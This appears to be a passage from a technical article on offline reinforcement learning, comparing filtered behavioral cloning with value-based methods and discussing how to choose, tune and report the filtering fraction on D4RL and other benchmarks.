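A value-based method solves the problem because it learns from the s1 episodes that s2 is worth 1. It then also assigns a value of 1 to the action that leads from s0 to s2, although every recorded episode with that action failed.

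Neural networks might still stitch by generalizing, so the same researchers tested this on a task where a point moves around a wall to a goal. In the easier dataset, some trajectories go up from the start and others go from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods and better than %BC, whose filter tends to keep the trajectories that don't begin at the start. Decision Transformer failed completely, because it takes past states as input and continues the trajectory that began with them.

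The harder dataset adds trajectories that go right from the start. On this dataset, RvS did no better than %BC, which suggests that it had only been following the most common behavior before. TD3+BC also did poorly, so using values doesn't guarantee success.

Offline RL also outscores 10%BC on the maze benchmarks. In AntMaze's umaze, where about half the trajectories already reach the goal, *CORL* reports 65.8 for 10%BC and 77.0 for IQL. In medium-diverse, 10%BC scores 5.8 and IQL 73.8. In Maze2D, where a ball has to reach a goal but the data shows it wandering between other points, 10%BC averages 12.6, IQL 46.2 and ReBRAC 96.8.

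Conditioning on a goal can also handle such data, without learning values. Emmons and colleagues found that RvS-G, the version of RvS that takes a goal instead of a return, averaged 53.5 on AntMaze. They suggest that the goal's coordinates help the network generalize across space. RvS-G must be given the goal's location, which %BC and ordinary offline RL do not need.

### What the higher scores cost

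Computing time is no longer a strong reason to prefer cloning on tasks with small states. With Jackson and colleagues' code, one million updates on HalfCheetah medium-expert take 1.7 minutes for BC, 4.0 for IQL and 6.8 for ReBRAC on a single GPU.

Tuning is the larger difficulty. The published scores of offline RL methods usually come after many trials in the environment, which a user with only a dataset can't run. To measure how much this matters, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies, tests them one episode at a time and deploys the one that looks best.

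No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC had the top score on five of them for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did on four. A combination of the two, which applies IQL's weights to ReBRAC's cloning term, beat ReBRAC on six datasets for every number of test episodes. The three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never beat plain BC outside locomotion.

This kind of test would be the fairest for %BC, which has few settings and works reasonably well on many datasets with X fixed at 10%. Until someone runs it, filtered cloning is easiest to justify over ReBRAC or IQL when the user can't test any policy before deployment and the data contains enough complete, successful episodes to copy.

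## Choosing and reporting the fraction

Chen and colleagues objected to %BC as a practical method because finding the best X requires runs in the environment. This objection applies to tuning X, not to filtering itself. A user can fix X in advance, or do a few test runs and report how many.

### What each practice allows a paper to claim

| How X is set | Test runs behind the choice | What the score estimates |
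|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | None | The result for a user who has only the dataset |
| Tuned with a stated number of runs | The stated number | The result for a user who can afford the same runs |
| Best value picked afterwards | One set for every value tried | A slightly optimistic ceiling for %BC |

The first row covers Emmons and colleagues, who fixed the fraction at 10%, and the second covers Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who chose between 2% and 10%. The third covers picking the best column for each dataset in Chen and colleagues' sweep.

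A score from the third row is still useful when %BC is the baseline. If a new method beats %BC even with the best X picked afterwards, the result is more convincing because the comparison favored %BC. But such a score can't show that %BC beats a method with fixed settings.

Many comparisons are instead unfair to %BC, because they compare a heavily tuned offline RL method with %BC at a fixed 10%. The extra tuning gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its algorithm. Jackson and colleagues suggest defining a method as an algorithm plus a range of values for each setting, with the same ranges on every dataset. For %BC, that means stating one set of candidate values of X and using it for every task.

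A fixed 10% is also somewhat tuned to D4RL, since it had the best average in the 2021 sweep on some of the same datasets. This is less of a problem on new data.

### How much picking the best inflates a score

Suppose four fractions are equally good, and the measured mean score of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The highest of the four will then be about 1.03s above the true score on average. The inflation grows slowly with the number of values tried:

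| Values tried | Average inflation of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 4 | 1.03s |
| 8 | 1.42s |
| 20 | 1.87s |
| 200 | 2.75s |

Here s is the standard error of a mean, which with three seeds is the spread between seeds divided by √3. If %BC varied as much as Decision Transformer did on Hopper medium-replay (a spread of 7.0), s would be 4.0, and the best of four equally good fractions would look about 4 points better than it is. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, choosing X for each dataset gains 1.2 points. This effect alone could explain that gain, because an average s of 1.2 would produce it.

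The inflation is smaller when the fractions really differ, and it almost disappears when one is far ahead. Retraining with the chosen X on new seeds and reporting only the new scores removes it. Testing the same policies for more episodes takes less compute but corrects only for luck in the test episodes, not for luck in training. That is enough for someone who will deploy that exact policy, since a policy that turned out well by chance is still good, but it isn't enough to support a claim about the method.

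### Choosing X from the data alone

In the Kitchen experiments of Emmons and colleagues, validation loss was too weakly correlated with the score for reliable tuning, although it is the obvious metric for choosing the fraction because %BC is supervised learning.

Using validation loss to choose X raises a further problem, because changing X changes what the clone is supposed to imitate. If the validation episodes come from the full dataset, the loss favors plain BC, which trained on that mixture. If they come from each filtered dataset, every candidate is scored on different data, and the one with the most uniform data looks best. It is fairer to hold out some of the best episodes and score every candidate on those, but this uses up scarce data and rewards copying lucky episodes if returns depend on chance.

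Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from recorded data. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), a common form, learns Q(s, a) for one fixed policy, then averages the value of that policy's actions over the recorded starting states. If FQE trains on the full dataset, it can in principle detect a clone that copies lucky gambles, because it averages over the gambles that lost as well as those that won.

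The evidence for FQE is mixed. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, cite earlier work on 2,560 policies, which FQE could often rank without new interaction with the environment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, compared FQE with two simpler criteria on simulated industrial control, energy management and stock trading, and none was best in every case. Choosing policies at random was competitive, especially when the user could test only a few.

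One of their simpler criteria, the average difference between a policy's actions and the recorded ones, often did reasonably well. But it would be a poor way to choose X, because on unfiltered validation data it has the same bias towards plain BC as validation loss.

FQE also has its own settings, which *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes still need tuning in the environment. The paper proposes TOReL, which chooses settings from offline data alone. In tests with ReBRAC, tuning by trial in the environment took many interactions to match TOReL's choice, and on Walker2d it never matched it within the budget tested.

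Some shortcuts that work for value-based methods aren't available to %BC. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, picks settings by the trained critic's average predicted value. A %BC policy has no critic, so its user would have to train one just to choose X, and at that point it makes sense to try IQL as well.

Another option is to build a simulator from the data. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds one with a nearest-neighbor model of the recorded transitions and uses it to choose settings for agents that will later learn online. One could run each clone in such a model, but the model is least reliable in states far from the data, where clones tend to fail.

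A simpler approach is to use the X that worked best on similar tasks where testing is easy. Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of training runs from many datasets and took the median of each setting as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, the new defaults raised the average score of six algorithms from 0.47 to 0.70, compared with 0.93 for full tuning. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the average return in the dataset. The six algorithms included plain BC but not %BC, so it is unknown whether X transfers equally well.

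### Spending a few test runs

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov suggest reporting the score as a function of B, the number of policies a user can test. They assume that the user picks B of the N trained policies at random, tests them accurately and keeps the best. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as V₁ to V_N, the expected result is

Σ Vᵢ · C(i − 1, B − 1) / C(N, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This version never tests the same policy twice. It matches their results for Hopper, although the formula they print allows repeats. The calculation needs no training beyond the original sweep.

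Their Hopper results, in raw returns, show why the budget matters:

| Policies tested | Plain BC (3 settings) | CQL (30 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

A paper that reported only the best settings would show CQL ahead by 653 points, but a user who could test three policies would do better with BC.

The next table applies the same formula to X, with the scores from Chen and colleagues' four fractions:

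| Fractions tested | Hopper medium-replay | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 47.0 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 117.8 |
| 3 | 67.6 | 131.2 |
| 4 | 70.6 | 138.9 |
| Always 10%, no tests | 70.6 | 28.5 |

Keeping the default 10% of the data works as well on Hopper as testing every fraction. On Breakout, it does much worse than choosing a fraction at random, and even two test runs would help a lot. Test runs are therefore most useful when the data differs from the D4RL locomotion datasets on which 10% became standard.

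These figures assume accurate tests. If returns vary between episodes with standard deviation σ, a difference of d between two policies equals two standard errors after about 8σ²/d² episodes per policy. With σ = 20, detecting a difference of 20 points at that level takes 8 episodes per policy, and detecting a difference of 5 takes 128. A few test episodes are therefore enough to avoid a bad X but not to choose between 10% and 25%.

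Very short tests can favor worse policies. Jackson and colleagues found a group of ReBRAC policies on Hopper medium whose average returns were lower than those of the best policies but whose peak returns were higher. When they simulated testing each policy for a single episode, the chance of preferring one of these "distractor policies" rose as they compared more policies. Testing a few fractions for several episodes each is safer than testing many fractions for one episode each.

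If the policy can keep learning after deployment, testing also uses interactions that could go to training. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that deciding step by step which policies to test and fine-tune worked better than committing to one at the start or splitting the budget equally.

The largest test of a tuned X is by Omi and colleagues, who trained 22,800 %BC policies, 200 for each of 114 datasets. Each run drew a percentile threshold between 0 and 90, so it kept between 10% and 100% of the data, and also drew a learning rate, network size and other settings. The scores below average the best quarter of runs on each dataset, then average across datasets after dropping the highest and lowest quarters:

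| Datasets | Plain BC | %BC with tuned X |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 0.573 | 0.691 |
| Kitchen | 1.735 | 1.692 |
| PointMaze | 0.188 | 0.223 |
| Locomotion and other MuJoCo tasks | 1.020 | 1.028 |

None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty, but scores on individual datasets changed much more. On door-opening data that came partly from cloned policies, tuning X along with everything else raised the score from 0.25 to 0.71. On medium data for a humanoid that has to stand up, it lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.32. The score can drop even though the search included values near 100%, because a setting that is harmful over most of its range lowers the average of the best quarter.

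On Atari, tuned %BC ranked first of five algorithms and plain BC second, with only 100,000 states per game. This is consistent with the poor results of 10%BC in 2021, because tuning can avoid a harmful cut by keeping nearly all the data. All runs lasted 50 epochs, so those with the strictest cuts took about a tenth as many gradient steps as plain BC, which probably made the best fraction larger.

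Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 runs as a practical budget for tuning all settings together. The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of the algorithm-dataset combinations they examined. A sweep of X at one badly chosen learning rate can therefore mislead even with many seeds. They released the score and settings of every policy, so anyone can plot score against X for each dataset.

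### Weighting episodes instead of cutting

A soft weight avoids choosing a sharp threshold. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) combine such a weight with the penalty described earlier and call the result ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). They sort episodes into 20 bins by return, and training draws from bin b with a probability proportional to

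f / (f + λ) · exp(−(best return − mean return of b) / κ)

where f is the share of all episodes in the bin. The exponential favors high returns, and κ sets how strongly. The first factor, with λ = 0.01, stops crowded bins from dominating. An episode in a bin with 0.5% of the data gets about 34 times the weight of one in a bin with 50%, before the exponential has any effect.

The new parameter that replaces X is κ. Nguyen and colleagues set it to the best return minus the return at the 90th percentile, so it adapts to each dataset. For returns spread evenly from 0 to 100, the effective share of the data, calculated as for Hong and colleagues' weights, would be:

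| Percentile used to set κ | κ | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 1 | 5% |
| 90th | 10 | 20% |
| 50th | 50 | 76% |
| 0th (lowest return) | 100 | 92% |

On the three Walker2d datasets tested, the 99th, 90th and 50th percentiles all worked well, but the 0th percentile did worse than no weighting on the medium-expert dataset. A wide range of κ therefore seems acceptable, though the test covers only Walker2d.

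They also compared weighting with a hard cut to the top 10% of trajectories. These are average normalized scores on nine D4RL datasets, with ten seeds:

| Training data for RvS-R | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes, equal weight | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| Top 10% only | 56.5 | 71.8 |
| All episodes, weighted | 61.7 | 76.5 |

With the penalty, weighting beats the cut by 4.7 points, well beyond the noise, and scores higher on seven of the nine datasets. Nguyen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Training only on the top episodes brings the data closer to what an expert would produce, but makes the result depend heavily on a few episodes. Weighting lets the other episodes keep some influence.

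But this evidence concerns return-conditioned policies rather than plain cloning. CWBC also beats the filtered BC of Emmons and colleagues, 76.5 to 74.0, but the two methods differ in the return input and the penalty as well as the weights. The net gain comes entirely from the medium and medium-replay data, and filtered BC leads by 1.4 points on medium-expert. Hong and colleagues' experiments give more direct support for replacing the cut because they include weighted BC without a return input.

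Weighting doesn't correct for luck, since lucky episodes still get the largest weights. The rule for κ also fails when a tenth or more of the episodes tie for the best return, as in the medium AntMaze datasets, because κ is then 0. A success filter is the better choice in that case. With weighting, RvS-R averaged 29.2 on AntMaze, compared with 41.4 for cloning only the successes.

### An order of checks

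The first four checks need no training and can rule out most bad values of X.

1. **Plot the returns.** Look for a gap between groups of episodes, and find out how many policies produced the data.
2. **Count what survives.** List the episodes and timesteps left at 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. About 20 episodes were enough for HalfCheetah, but one or two were far too few for Kitchen.
3. **Look for ties.** Count the episodes whose return exactly equals the threshold. If there are many, filter by success or rank by something else.
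4. **Estimate the luck.** If the file records which policy produced each episode, divide the variance of returns within policies by the total variance. For two equally common policies with mean returns of 40 and 90 and a standard deviation of 10 each, the result is 14%. With means of 40 and 50, it is 80%, and ranking single episodes mostly selects for chance. This is an upper limit on luck, because it includes variation in the policy's own actions, which a clone may be able to copy.
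5. **Train a coarse grid.** Values of 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% cover the range in roughly equal ratios. Include 100% to show whether filtering helps at all, and a value below 10% to show whether the score is still rising there. Add a random 10% as a control.
6. **Report the whole curve.** Give the score at every X with its spread across seeds, and mark the value chosen and how.

Someone who can't run any policy has to stop after the fourth check and choose X from the results of the first four. The grid is still worth training if even a few test runs are possible.

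A paper should also state whether X counts timesteps or trajectories, how many of each remain after filtering, how it ranks episodes and breaks ties, and how many gradient steps it uses for each value of X. Omi and colleagues' general advice also applies to choosing X, so papers should report the values searched, the search procedure, the search budget and the rule for selecting the final value.

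Scores for each dataset are more useful than an average across datasets. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets from their collection, and in roughly 20–25% of these sets the best algorithm was different from the best on the full collection. Chen and colleagues' sweep of X covers only eight datasets, so its ranking of fractions could easily change if other datasets were chosen.

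The exact dataset version belongs in the report too. In Omi and colleagues' Kitchen results, filtering helps on "mixed" and hurts on "partial", the reverse of what Emmons and colleagues found. The two labels may be swapped in the newer library, as its published descriptions suggest.
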